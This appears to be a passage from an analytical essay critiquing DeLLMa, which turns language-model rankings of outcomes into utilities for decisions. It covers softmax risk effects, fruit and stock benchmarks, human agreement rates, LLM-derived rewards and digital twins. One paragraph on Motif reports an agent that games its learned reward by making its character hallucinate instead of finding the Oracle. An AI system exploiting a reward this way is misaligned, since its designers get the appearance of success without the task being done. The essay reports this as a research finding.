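The function cosh grows as its argument moves away from zero, and s is greater than t, so peaches have the higher average utility at every temperature. At T = 1, the four utilities are 0.79, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which gives peaches an average of 0.40 and apples 0.10. Peaches come out far ahead even though the first farmer shouldn't plant them.

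The softmax widens the gaps between good harvests and narrows the gaps between bad ones. No utility can fall below zero, so a disaster's utility is only slightly lower than a poor year's. Even if a frost would bankrupt the farmer, frosted peaches would still rank last with a utility of 0.01.

We can measure the attitude to risk that each temperature builds in. Take an even chance of the best and worst harvests, with scores of 2.29 and −2.29, and ask what score a guaranteed harvest would need to be equally good. Someone who cared only about the average score would answer zero. The softmax gives T · ln cosh(s/T):

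| Temperature | Score of an equally good guaranteed harvest |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| Very high | Close to 0 |

At low temperatures, the program ranks crops almost entirely by their best harvest. At high temperatures, it comes close to ranking them by average score. In between, it ranks a riskier crop somewhat above a safer one with the same average score, even though the farmer never mentioned risk.

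With the scores from choix, the softmax temperature can change which crop comes out best, even though the ranking stays the same. Apples come out best with plain averages, peaches with a softmax at temperature 1, and apples again with a softmax at temperature 20. The switch from peaches back to apples happens at a temperature of about 14.

The "action" option has a different problem. It makes each action's utilities add up to 1, and crossed sampling gives every action the same number of states, n, so every action's average is 1/n. In the example, the peach utilities at temperature 1 are 0.99 and 0.01, the apple utilities are 0.81 and 0.19, and both fruits average 0.5. The plain average used in the paper therefore cannot rank the actions, and this option needs some other way to choose one.

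The paper's method and experiment sections don't mention alpha, the temperature or the softmax option used for the published results. One diagram shows two apple harvests with utilities of 0.75 and 0.34. These add up to more than 1, which neither softmax option allows. Liu and colleagues may have rescaled the utilities, skipped the softmax or picked the numbers for illustration. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know these settings, since they can change the decision.

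### What mistakes can reveal about the gaps

The best argument for treating Bradley-Terry scores as cardinal utilities assumes that the ranker perceives utilities with some random error. Such a ranker will often put two harvests of similar value in the wrong order, but will seldom rank a terrible harvest above a superb one. How often the order changes between calls would then show how far apart the harvests are in value.

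This could separate the two farmers. Suppose the ranker's errors are large enough that four units of utility correspond to a score gap of 1. If it ranks by the first farmer's utilities, the best harvest beats the second in 73% of rankings, and the third beats the worst in 78%. If it ranks by the second farmer's utilities, the figures are 82% and 68%. With enough rankings, the fit would recover the right gaps in both cases, and the average score would be higher for apples with the first farmer and for peaches with the second.

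If this defence is right, the program should average the raw scores and drop the softmax, because under the model a score is already a utility in different units. Taking its exponential replaces the recovered utility function with one that favours gambles.

The defence needs far more repetition than DeLLMa provides, and it needs the model to give different answers when the harvests are close. But when Liu and colleagues asked language models directly which action to choose, they noticed that all the answers to a question often agreed, even at sampling temperatures much higher than 0.5. Ranking 32 harvests leaves more room for variation than picking one fruit, so rankings may be less stable. If they are just as stable, there will be few reversals to learn from.

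A comparison can also be easy for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap. If two peach harvests differ only in price, a competent model would rank the one with the higher price first every time, whether the difference was worth ten dollars or ten thousand. The fitted gap would be huge in both cases. If the choice is between peaches with a high price and low yield and apples with a low price and high yield, the model might rank them inconsistently because the calculation is hard. The fitted gap would then be small, even if the harvests differed in value by thousands of dollars. The scores measure how reliably the model can tell two harvests apart, which is only sometimes a good guide to how much the difference matters.

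Even if the model's errors were ideal, its scores would not reflect the farmer's attitude to risk. If the model estimated revenue in dollars with errors of constant size, its scores would rise in proportion to revenue. Choosing actions by their average score would then suit a farmer who wanted the highest average revenue, but not one who would accept a lower average to avoid a ruinous year.

### Asking about differences and gambles

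In the peach-and-apple example, we could find out which crop has the higher average by asking one more question, whether choosing apples would help the farmer more in a frost than choosing peaches would in a mild spring. If it would, apples have the higher average. These two gains are 5 and 4 for the first farmer and 3 and 6 for the second, so apples have the higher average only for the first.

The same idea works with more states. With crossed sampling, the difference between two actions is

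EU(a) − EU(b) ≈ (1/n) · Σₛ [U(s, a) − U(s, b)]

For two fruits and 64 states, the program needs only 64 differences, one for each state. The model could judge which fruit does better in each state and by how much. But the "how much" judgments would be numerical ratings and would have the same weaknesses as ratings in other tasks. They would also leave out the farmer's caution unless the question asked how much each difference mattered to her, as well as how many dollars it was worth.

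The classical interview measures attitudes to risk directly by asking about gambles. The first farmer would say that the two middle harvests are worth as much as a 60% and a 50% chance of the best one, and the second farmer would say 40% and 30%. Apples are the better choice for a farmer whose two percentages add up to more than 100%.

A language model can answer questions about gambles too, but we need to know whose attitude to risk the answers express. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered language models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and, for each one, estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. There were 512 such sequences. Barkan and colleagues estimated a utility function for each model from its decisions. They found that the choices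 were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given the models' own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too optimistic.

Here is how such decisions can reveal a utility function. Let no change in money have a utility of 0, a gain of $1 a utility of 1, and a loss of $1 a utility of −L. A model with success probability p should accept when

p > L / (1 + L)

If it accepts only when it estimates its chance of winning at above 70%, L is about 2.3, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one.

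Many of the larger models accepted far fewer contracts by the end of a sequence, although their estimates of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. A model might also have declined contracts because it had learned from its failures that its estimates were too high. Either way, the experiment measured how the models behaved with their own simulated money. A model that ranks gambles for the farmer could apply the same caution to her decision, whether or not she shares it.

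It may be better for the language model to rank all the harvests and for the farmer to answer gamble questions about only a few, such as those a quarter, half and three quarters of the way down the list. With the best harvest at 100 and the worst at 0, her answers would fix the utilities of those three, and a program could space the utilities of the rest evenly between these fixed points. This would take about as many questions as the short interview about money. Even spacing would miss a steep drop, such as the point where a poor year becomes a bankruptcy, so the farmer would need to answer a separate question about it.

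## Do decisions and trained agents improve with these rankings?

DeLLMa chose the right option far more often than language models did when asked directly, on both problems that Liu and colleagues tested. Its best scores were 73.3% for fruits and 64.2% for stocks, against 33.3% and 35.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview. But each test covers only a single year or month, and models score worse on the fruit test if they rely on the figures in the prompt. Researchers also train software agents on such rankings, and those gains are easier to interpret.

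### Fruits and stocks

In the fruit problem, the farmer chooses among apples, avocados, grapes, grapefruit, lemons, peaches and pears. The right answer is the fruit with the highest price multiplied by yield in California in 2022. Liu and colleagues made a problem from every combination of two or more fruits, 120 in all. A newly planted pear tree takes years to bear fruit, so this is really a test of forecasting next year's market.

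In the stock problem, an investor with $10,000 buys one stock on December 1, 2023 and sells it on December 29. The choices are AMD, Disney, GameStop, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The prompt gives 24 monthly prices for each, and the right answer is the stock with the highest return. The seven stocks also make 120 problems.

Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa with three simpler ways of using GPT-4. In the zero-shot method, the model gets the goal, the options and the context, and answers once. In self-consistency, the model answers the same prompt five times with some randomness, and its most common answer becomes the decision. In their version of chain-of-thought, the model lists the unknowns, estimates how likely each one is, and then decides. This resembles DeLLMa, except that no program samples states or calculates utilities.

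DeLLMa beat all three on average in both problems. The table shows its best results next to those of o1-preview, which answered the zero-shot prompt:

| | Fruits | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa, 64 states per option | 73.3% (88 of 120) | 64.2% (77 of 120) |
| o1-preview, asked directly | 33.3% (40 of 120) | 35.0% (42 of 120) |
| Random choice | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The last row is calculated from the number of options in each problem. There are 21 problems with two options, 35 with three, 35 with four, 21 with five, 7 with six and 1 with seven. A random choice is right in 36.4 of them on average, so o1-preview did barely better than chance.

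All these models are now old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 from early 2024, and o1-preview from September 2024. Newer models might do much better when asked directly, but running the same problems on them would prove little, because their training data probably include the fruit prices from 2022 and the share prices from December 2023. A fair test would need fruit and share prices from after the newer models' training data ends.

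Liu and colleagues chose December 2023 for the stocks so that the answers could not be in GPT-4's training data. The fruit test lacks this protection because the 2022 harvest was over before any of the models came out. The low scores on direct questions suggest that the models were not simply reproducing memorized answers, but less specific information about the market in their training data could still have influenced the rankings.

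### More states and more overlap

DeLLMa's accuracy on fruits rose steadily with the number of sampled states. With 25% overlap between minibatches, GPT-4 scored 60.0% with 16 states per fruit and 73.3% with 64. The gain was probably closer to a constant amount per doubling of states, about seven points per doubling between 16 and 64. Each further gain of that size would then require adding twice as many states as the last. Liu and colleagues call the trend linear, but they doubled the number of states at each step, from 4 to 64.

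With 16 states per fruit, accuracy also rose as the overlap between minibatches increased from none to 75%. This may be because the minibatches were better linked, or because the model ranked the same harvests more often. Showing which matters would require a test that holds the number of calls fixed.

The simplest version of DeLLMa ranks 50 state-action pairs in one batch. The full version did as well with 8 states per fruit (16 to 48 pairs), so the full version's advantage doesn't come only from a larger sample.

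### What 120 problems can show

The order of the seven fruits by 2022 revenue determines the answer to every fruit problem. The best fruit appears in 63 problems and is the right answer in all of them. The second-best is the right answer in another 31. Someone who knew only the top two would get at least 94 problems right, or 78%, which is more than DeLLMa's best score.

One mistake can also cause many failures. A method that had the whole list right except for swapping the top two would fail all 32 problems that contain both and score 88 out of 120. DeLLMa's best result is also 88, though this may be a coincidence. DeLLMa uses the same market report and the same kind of forecast in every problem, so even without a fixed list, it is likely to repeat a mistake about one fruit.

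The margin of error on 73.3% would be about eight points either way if the problems were independent, but they are closer to a single test of how well a method orders seven fruits in one year. DeLLMa's lead over o1-preview is too large to come from a few lucky guesses, but it could depend on how one or two fruits did that year.

### The grapefruit problem

One fruit did have an unexpected result in 2022. The table below gives each fruit's revenue per acre. Most of the 2021 figures come from Liu and colleagues' prompts. The 2021 figure for peaches and the 2022 figures for all fruits except citrus come from *Pacific Region Noncitrus Fruit & Nut* (2023), published by the US Department of Agriculture's statistics service (USDA NASS). The 2022 citrus figures are for the 2021–22 season and come from the agency's *Citrus Fruits 2023 Summary* (2023).

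| Fruit | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit | $11,119 | at most $5,859 |
| Peaches | $10,302 | $11,479 |
| Lemons | $9,972 | at most $10,878 |
| Pears | $8,814 | $10,944 |
| Avocados | $6,974 | $10,414 |
| Grapes | $6,283 | $6,650 |
| Apples | $4,636 | $5,406 |

Grapefruit went from first place to last or second to last. Its exact place is uncertain because of how the department prices citrus. The prompts use the on-tree price, which leaves out picking and hauling costs. The 2022 figures in the table use the higher packinghouse-door price, so they are upper limits.

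This matters for an example that Liu and colleagues present as a success for DeLLMa, in which a farmer has to choose between apples and grapefruit. When asked directly, GPT-4 multiplied price by yield, found that grapefruit brought in more than twice as much per acre, and recommended it. DeLLMa recommended apples, which Liu and colleagues give as the right answer.

At the packinghouse-door price of $13.02 a box, grapefruit would still have brought in more per acre than apples in 2022. Apples brought in more only if the on-tree price of grapefruit was below about $12.01. It probably was, because the prompt's on-tree price for the previous season is $2.76 below the packinghouse-door price. Oranges had a similar gap in 2021–22. *California Yields Most Citrus per Acre* (McGill, 2022) reports an on-tree price of $21.10 a box for California oranges, about $3 less than at the packinghouse door.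 With a gap of $2.76, grapefruit would have brought in about $4,600 an acre, roughly $800 less than apples.

The answer is therefore probably right, but a farmer in September 2021 had little reason to expect it. The price of California grapefruit halved in 2021–22 while prices in Florida and Texas rose. The share of California's crop sold fresh fell from 86% to 41%, with the rest going to processors. GPT-4's summary of the national market report mentioned smaller harvests and rising prices. Grapefruit was a sensible choice given that information, even though it counted as a wrong answer in the test.

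DeLLMa reached the right decision from a ranking that was almost certainly wrong, given the figures in the prompt. GPT-4 ranked an apple harvest with a higher price and an unchanged yield first, but the price of apples would have to rise by 140% for that harvest to earn as much as an average grapefruit harvest. The decision turned out to be right because the grapefruit price later collapsed.

### A rule that needs no language model

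Applying a simple rule to all 120 problems shows how much grapefruit affects the overall scores. The rule multiplies each fruit's 2021 price by its yield and picks the fruit with the highest result. It always picks grapefruit when it is available, so it fails all 63 problems that include it. If on-tree citrus prices were as far below packinghouse-door prices as they were the year before, the rule gets 45 of the other 57 problems right and scores 37.5% overall, close to o1-preview's 33.3%.

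Liu and colleagues were surprised that the simpler methods often did worse than random guessing when there were many options. The rule also does worse than guessing on the problems with six fruits. Six of these seven problems include grapefruit, so the rule gets only one right, or 14%, while random guessing would get 17%. A model that did its arithmetic correctly could therefore fall below chance on these problems without any failure of reasoning. Liu and colleagues instead think that the simpler methods repeat the mood of the market report and don't reason about what else might happen.

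To get 88 answers right, DeLLMa must have rejected grapefruit at least 31 times. Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments makes it less likely that these rejections had a good basis, such as a forecast that grapefruit prices would fall.

### Removing the forecast

To find out how much the forecast contributes, Liu and colleagues replaced it with one in which every value of a factor is equally likely. They also tried leaving out one factor at random, and adding factors that were redundant or unhelpful. All these tests used 16 states per fruit:

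| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| All values equally likely | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor left out | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Extra factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got just two fewer of the 120 problems right with the uniform forecast. Most of their gain over direct questions must therefore come from parts of the procedure other than estimating which states are probable, such as generating many different states, ranking harvests in them, or averaging the results.

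Claude 3 got ten fewer problems right when its forecasts were replaced. This is strange because those forecasts were barely better than chance, so replacing them should have done little harm. The test has so few independent answers that the drop may be due to chance in how one or two fruits moved.

The uniform forecast also removes the obvious reason to avoid grapefruit. If each fruit's price and yield are as likely to rise as to fall by similar amounts, the fruit that earned the most in 2021 should usually still be the best choice. GPT-4 was right in 70 problems with this forecast, so it must have chosen another fruit in at least 13 problems. Peaches were only 7% behind grapefruit, and chance in the sampled states could explain some of these cases. The rest suggest that GPT-4's rankings did not follow the revenue figures in the prompt.

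There are several possible reasons. GPT-4 may have given weight to the citrus disease mentioned in the market summary, compared fruits by price change instead of total revenue, or drawn on training data about the 2022 market. The forecast may also have had some influence after all, since Liu and colleagues don't say whether the ranking prompt still contained GPT-4's likelihood phrases when the sampling was uniform.

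Ranking the same harvests with a program could separate some of these explanations. The program would take the prices and yields in the prompt, assume that every rise or fall is, say, 15%, and sort the harvests by revenue. If its rankings scored around 38% and GPT-4's scored 60%, the gain would come from the places where the two rankings differ. It would take several more harvest years to find out whether those differences reflect good judgement or luck.

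### Picking the winner and making a good decision

The stock test has a different weakness. It gives a method credit for picking the month's best performer, but under expected utility theory, the right choice is the option with the highest average return, which may rarely be the best performer.

Suppose an investor can choose a fund that always gains 1% or either of two stocks, each of which has an even and independent chance of gaining or losing 10%. The fund has the highest expected return, but it beats both stocks only when both fall, which happens a quarter of the time. Each stock comes first, or ties for first, half the time. In a test like this one, the investor would therefore score 50% for picking a stock and only 25% for picking the fund, even though the fund is the better choice. SPY is at a similar disadvantage in the real test, since it averages hundreds of companies and will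 seldom beat the best of six individual stocks.

This may partly explain why One-vs-All did better than Rank2Pairs on stocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparisons among the poorer outcomes only added noise. But One-vs-All also counts only the top outcome in each ranking, which favours volatile stocks because they are the most likely to finish a month in first place. Rank2Pairs did slightly better on fruits, where the lower parts of the rankings seem to have contained useful information.

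Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Choosing pears over peaches in 2022 would have cost the farmer 5% of her revenue, and choosing apples would have cost more than half, but both count as wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how much the chosen option earned as a share of what the best available option earned. The full versions of DeLLMa lead on this measure for fruits too. This measure is more useful to a real farmer, although it still comes from a single harvest.

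### When one decision leads to another

Unlike choosing a fruit, many problems require a series of decisions. In *PlanU*, Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested DeLLMa on Blocksworld, a planning exercise in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. Each move had a 20% chance of failing and leaving the blocks where they were. Because DeLLMa makes only one decision, they treated each whole task as a single choice. They ran DeLLMa on Mistral-7B, a small model with public weights.

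| Moves needed | Tasks | DeLLMa | Chain-of-thought | PlanU | Chance that no move fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 59.5% | 51.4% | 100% | 64% |
| 4 | 76 | 9.2% | 27.6% | 80.3% | 41% |
| 6 | 145 | 4.1% | 13.1% | 55.9% | 26% |
| 8 | 143 | 0% | 0% | 21.7% | 17% |

The last column is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of moves. An agent that commits to the shortest plan and can't react to a failed move is unlikely to beat this figure. DeLLMa came close to it on two-move tasks but fell far below it on longer ones, so many of its plans must have been wrong even before a move failed. PlanU, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, can exceed the figure because it observes the result of each move while it searches for a plan.

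Deng and colleagues compared DeLLMa with their own method, PlanU, on a kind of problem that DeLLMa was not built for. They also tested PlanU with much stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but report DeLLMa's results only for Mistral-7B, so some of its collapse may come from the small model. DeLLMa would still lack feedback with any model, and Liu and colleagues themselves list sequential decisions among the cases it may not suit.

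A much simpler test by Deng and colleagues may reveal more about the rankings. An investor chooses between stock A, which always earns 0.9, and stock B, which has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. The expected profits are 0.9 and 0.6, so A is clearly better. DeLLMa did poorly here too, as did several other methods.

Deng and colleagues don't trace the reason, but a perfect ranking could produce this mistake. The correct order of the three outcomes is B's success, then A, then B's failure. If the Bradley-Terry fit uses a penalty on the squares of the scores, it spaces the three evenly, at s, 0 and −s. The averages are then:

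A: 0

B: 0.6 · s + 0.4 · (−s) = 0.2 · s

B wins, whatever the size of s. The ranking doesn't show that A's 0.9 is almost as good as 1 and far better than 0. This is the same loss of information as in the choice between peaches and apples, and a better ranker would not fix it.

### Training agents on a model's preferences

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to increase a score called the reward. A good reward function is hard to write by hand when the task is open-ended, so researchers have had language models compare situations the agent might meet and fitted a reward function to the answers.

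Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues developed this approach in *Motif* (2023), using NetHack, a computer game in which a character explores a dungeon and short text messages describe events. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, reads the messages from two moments of play and picks the better one. A neural network then learns to score each message so that the scores predict these choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

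This network can score messages that the language model never compared, whereas DeLLMa has scores only for the harvests it has ranked. This makes the method practical, because the language model only has to label a fixed set of comparisons before training begins. After that, the agent can play for as long as necessary with only the small network rewarding it.

Surprisingly, the agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on this reward alone reached higher game scores than agents trained directly to raise the score. In one respect, this is better evidence than the fruit test, because the game computes the score itself and an agent can play it many times under varying conditions, so one unlucky event can't decide the outcome. The gain probably arose because the language model's preferences reward useful steps, such as finding a staircase, long before those steps raise the score.

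Unlike a farmer choosing from a list of fruits, a trained agent can also exploit mistakes in the reward function. One NetHack task is to find a character called the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent trained on both the task's reward and the reward fitted to the rankings learned to make its character hallucinate, so that other creatures could look like the Oracle. The agent collected the task's reward without finding her. Rankings that are accurate for ordinary play may be unreliable in the strange situations that a trained agent seeks out.

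When Bradley-Terry scores are used as rewards, the designer has to choose a zero point, and the choice can change what the agent learns to do. Adding 1 to every score doesn't affect the farmer's single choice of fruit, but an agent's rewards add up over time. If one route to the goal takes 5 steps and another takes 20, the extra 1 per step adds 5 points to the shorter route and 20 to the longer one.

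Wang, Sun and colleagues extended the method from text to pictures in *RL-VLM-F* (2024). They gave a vision-language model two images from the agent's attempts and a written goal, such as folding a cloth, and the model picked the image closer to the goal. They tested this on simulated tasks that included moving objects and handling cloth and rope. Agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the model's scores for single images. Wang and colleagues describe those scores as noisy and inconsistent.

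Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) later changed both the timing and the form of the questions. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* had the language model label the agent's experience during training, so it didn't need the large collection of earlier play that *Motif* had required. The agents still performed well on hard NetHack tasks.

Luu and colleagues (2025) returned to ratings in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Their vision-language model rates a whole attempt at the task, and they adjusted the training to handle noisy and unevenly distributed ratings. They report better results than earlier methods, including those based on comparisons. The advantage of comparisons over ratings may therefore depend on the model, how much of an attempt it sees, and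 how the training handles its mistakes.

### Comparisons based on written feedback

In all these systems, the user states a goal once and the model does the remaining work. A person can also comment on results as they come in. This suits problems in which each trial is slow, such as finding a good irrigation schedule, where every attempt takes a season.

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for such problems. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, which predicts how good each untried setting would be and how uncertain that prediction is. It then chooses the next trial because it looks promising or would reduce the uncertainty. The method needs a number or a comparison for each trial, whereas a farmer is more likely to write that the fruit was sweet but the schedule used too much water.

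*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the user's comments and judge which of the tried settings the user would prefer. These judgements provide the utilities that Bayesian optimisation needs. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that the combination beat both conventional Bayesian optimisation and language models that chose the settings by themselves, especially when there was little feedback.

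The main benefit for the farmer is that she doesn't have to describe everything she wants in one sentence at the start. If she only realises how much she cares about water after seeing a schedule that uses a lot of it, she can say so in her next comment, and the model can revise its earlier comparisons. She can't do this with a crop that she plants once and keeps for decades, although she could comment on imagined harvests before deciding.

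## Do the rankings match what people prefer?

In DeLLMa's human study, language models and people preferred the same item in about two thirds of comparisons, and two people agreed about as often. But the participants were judging what would serve an imaginary farmer or trader, so the study can't show whether a ranker matches a real user's preferences. In studies that asked people about their own preferences, models have been better at predicting a typical answer than at predicting how one person's answers differ from another's.

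### Two versions of one study

Liu and colleagues showed annotators two state-action pairs at a time, in shuffled order, and asked which was better given the prompt. Annotators could also answer "uncertain". The results in the preprint of October 2024 differ from those in the version published at ICLR in 2025:

| | Preprint | ICLR version |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | The authors | The authors and five outside volunteers |
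| GPT-4 and annotators | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3 and annotators | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 and annotators | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| One annotator and another | 77.5% | 67.0% (±6.3%) |

In both versions, Liu and colleagues say that people agree with the models about as often as they agree with each other. The preprint's figures don't support this well, because its annotators agreed with each other 7 to 12 points more often than with the models. The ICLR version's figures support it much better, since each of the three models' agreement with people is within two points of the agreement between people. But the gap narrowed only because people agreed with each other less, as no model's agreement with people went up.

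Including volunteers may explain the drop, because the authors had designed the task and probably shared some ideas about how to judge a harvest. The calculation also changed. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues gave two annotators a fixed list and counted exact matches, while the ICLR figure pools the matches from every pair of annotators. The ICLR figure is probably a better guide to how much people agree, because it includes people who didn't help design the system.

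The comparison with people is still imprecise. The ICLR version refers to 412 pairs of items in the main text but 412 annotations in the appendix, which would cover fewer pairs if several people judged the same ones. With 412 independent judgements, the margin of error on GPT-4's 68.4% would be about 4.5 points either way, so its lead over the other two models could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues don't say what the ±6.3% measures or how they selected the pairs. The selection matters because people and models would agree more often if one harvest in each pair had both the higher price and the higher yield.

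### How much agreement is 68%?

Two judges who guessed at random would agree on half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Because the order was shuffled, each judge should have picked the first item about half the time, which makes chance agreement about 50%. GPT-4's kappa is then (0.684 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.37. Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 both get 0.31. Two annotators get 0.34, down from 0.55 in the preprint. Liu and colleagues call the agreement between models and people strong, which seems too generous for a kappa below 0.4.

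A low kappa doesn't necessarily make GPT-4 a poor judge, since the annotators make mistakes too. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each annotator finds it with probability q, and mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.67

This gives a q of about 0.79. GPT-4 would have to be right about 82% of the time to agree with annotators on 68.4% of pairs. With the preprint's figures, the annotators would be right 87% of the time and GPT-4 78%. GPT-4 therefore seems to judge about as well as a person on the ICLR version's figures, but noticeably worse on the preprint's.

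These estimates are too high if people and models make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4 ranked an apple harvest with a rising price above much more valuable grapefruit harvests. An annotator drawn to the word "increase" might have agreed with this wrong ranking.

DeLLMa's rankings contain no ties, so a model can never match an annotator who answers "uncertain". Liu and colleagues don't report how many "uncertain" answers they received or how they scored them. If they dropped these answers, the 68.4% agreement rate covers only pairs where annotators stated a preference. If they counted them as disagreements, and 10% of all answers were "uncertain", for example, then GPT-4 agreed with 76% of the preferences annotators stated.

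Agreement between people would also change, because either person can be uncertain. Suppose again that 10% of answers were "uncertain" and that two matching "uncertain" answers counted as agreement. If each annotator was uncertain about a random set of pairs, they agreed on about 81% of the pairs on which both had an opinion. If they were all uncertain about the same pairs, the figure is only 63%. People could therefore have agreed with each other more than with GPT-4, or much less, and publishing the individual answers would show which.

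### Judging for someone else

The prompts gave the goal of maximising profit, and the annotators judged which outcome would serve it for the farmer or the trader, not for themselves. Their disagreements are therefore mostly about facts, such as whether a higher price makes up for a lower yield when the prompt doesn't give the size of either change.

The study is a reasonable test of whether a model can apply a stated goal about as well as a person can. It can't detect a goal that leaves out something the user cares about. If the farmer also wanted to save water but hadn't said so, the model's rankings could match the annotators' on every pair and both could still be wrong about what she preferred.

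### Heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would want the United States to allocate donor hearts. Participants compared two possible results of an allocation policy, each described by six measures, such as the years of life gained per heart and the share of patients on the waiting list who survive a year. They could choose one or answer "too close to call".

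A program chose each question in light of the earlier answers and fitted a linear utility function for each participant:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is a policy's result on one measure, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the participant gives to that measure. The weights add up to 1.

The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions on average, and one answered 74. Another 22 gave up after an average of about eight. This is a good reason to let a language model make some of the comparisons, if it can predict people's answers.

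To test the fitted functions, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten more questions. The functions predicted 75.8% of the 260 answers, or 80.0% when the 12 "too close to call" answers were left out. Most of the errors were on close calls. When they also accepted predictions that missed by no more than 0.1 in utility, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

They then had language models predict the choices of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing. The basic prompt contained all of a participant's earlier answers and any explanations. A second prompt added the fitted weights and the linear function's prediction, which the model could override. A third method used the linear prediction unless the two options' scores were within 0.1 of each other, in which case the model decided using the second prompt.

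| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus the linear function | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Model decides close calls only | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The linear function alone predicted 82.3% of these participants' answers. That is only four more correct answers out of 130 than the best result in the table, so the function may not be better than a model that is given it. It predicted 12 to 23 more answers correctly than the basic prompt did. On close calls, the models' predictions were worse overall than the linear function's, even though the third method should have suited them because written explanations might reveal what a simple formula misses.

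These models were given dozens of each participant's own choices, while DeLLMa's ranker is given one sentence about the farmer. The program had also calculated which option was better on each measure and by how much, so there was little left to predict except the participant's values. The fruit problem is different because it mostly requires estimating revenue, which a model might do well even if it were bad at guessing people's values.

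The participants came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates, so they may not represent patients or the public. Zilberstein and colleagues also don't report how often participants would give the same answer twice. If someone changes one answer in ten when asked again, even a perfect account of their preferences can't predict every answer.

### The average person and a particular one

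The participants weighted the criteria differently. The average weight on years of life gained was 0.37 (standard deviation 0.17), and the average weight on survival on the waiting list was 0.28 (standard deviation 0.20). Zilberstein and colleagues averaged everyone's weights to design an allocation policy. This makes sense for a policy that has to serve everyone, but the average can misrepresent what an individual prefers.

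The sample comparison in their prompt shows how. The second column below gives the better policy on each measure, and the third gives the participants' average weights. The last column describes an invented person who cares more about survival on the waiting list and less about years of life gained. Her weights on those two measures are within one standard deviation of the average.

| Measure | Better policy, and by how much | Average weight | Her weight |
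|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | A, by 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Survival on the waiting list | B, by 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Transplants within a year | Equal | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Transplants for patients from poor areas | A, by 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | B, by 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance the heart travels | B, by 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Overall** | | **A, by 0.021** | **B, by 0.032** |

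A model that had learned the average weights perfectly would choose A for her, and she would choose B.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models can predict individuals. A digital twin is a language model whose prompt contains one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality and economic preferences. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on the same people and asked the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

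| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Almost all the gain in accuracy over random answers comes from the model's general knowledge of how people respond. More than 500 answers from the person added only 0.014 to the accuracy. They helped more with the correlation, but at 0.197 it is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

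The two measures differ because accuracy can be high without any knowledge of the individual. If half of a group answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 6, a model that always answers 5 has an accuracy of 0.92, but its answers don't distinguish the two halves. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from personality questionnaires. In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population, and GPT-4, the most convincing exception, succeeded only on some traits.

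The same caution applies to DeLLMa's agreement rates, because a model and an annotator may agree on comparisons that nearly everyone would judge the same way, such as preferring a good harvest at a high price to a poor one at a low price. Testing whether a ranker follows a particular user's preferences requires comparisons on which users differ.

Even average preferences can be hard to predict. Peng and colleagues found a statistically significant gap between the average person and the average twin on 105 of 164 outcomes. The typical gap was about a third of a standard deviation, which makes the twins' average roughly as accurate as a survey of ten people. This could give a researcher a useful quick estimate of public opinion, but it doesn't help much with a decision for one farmer.

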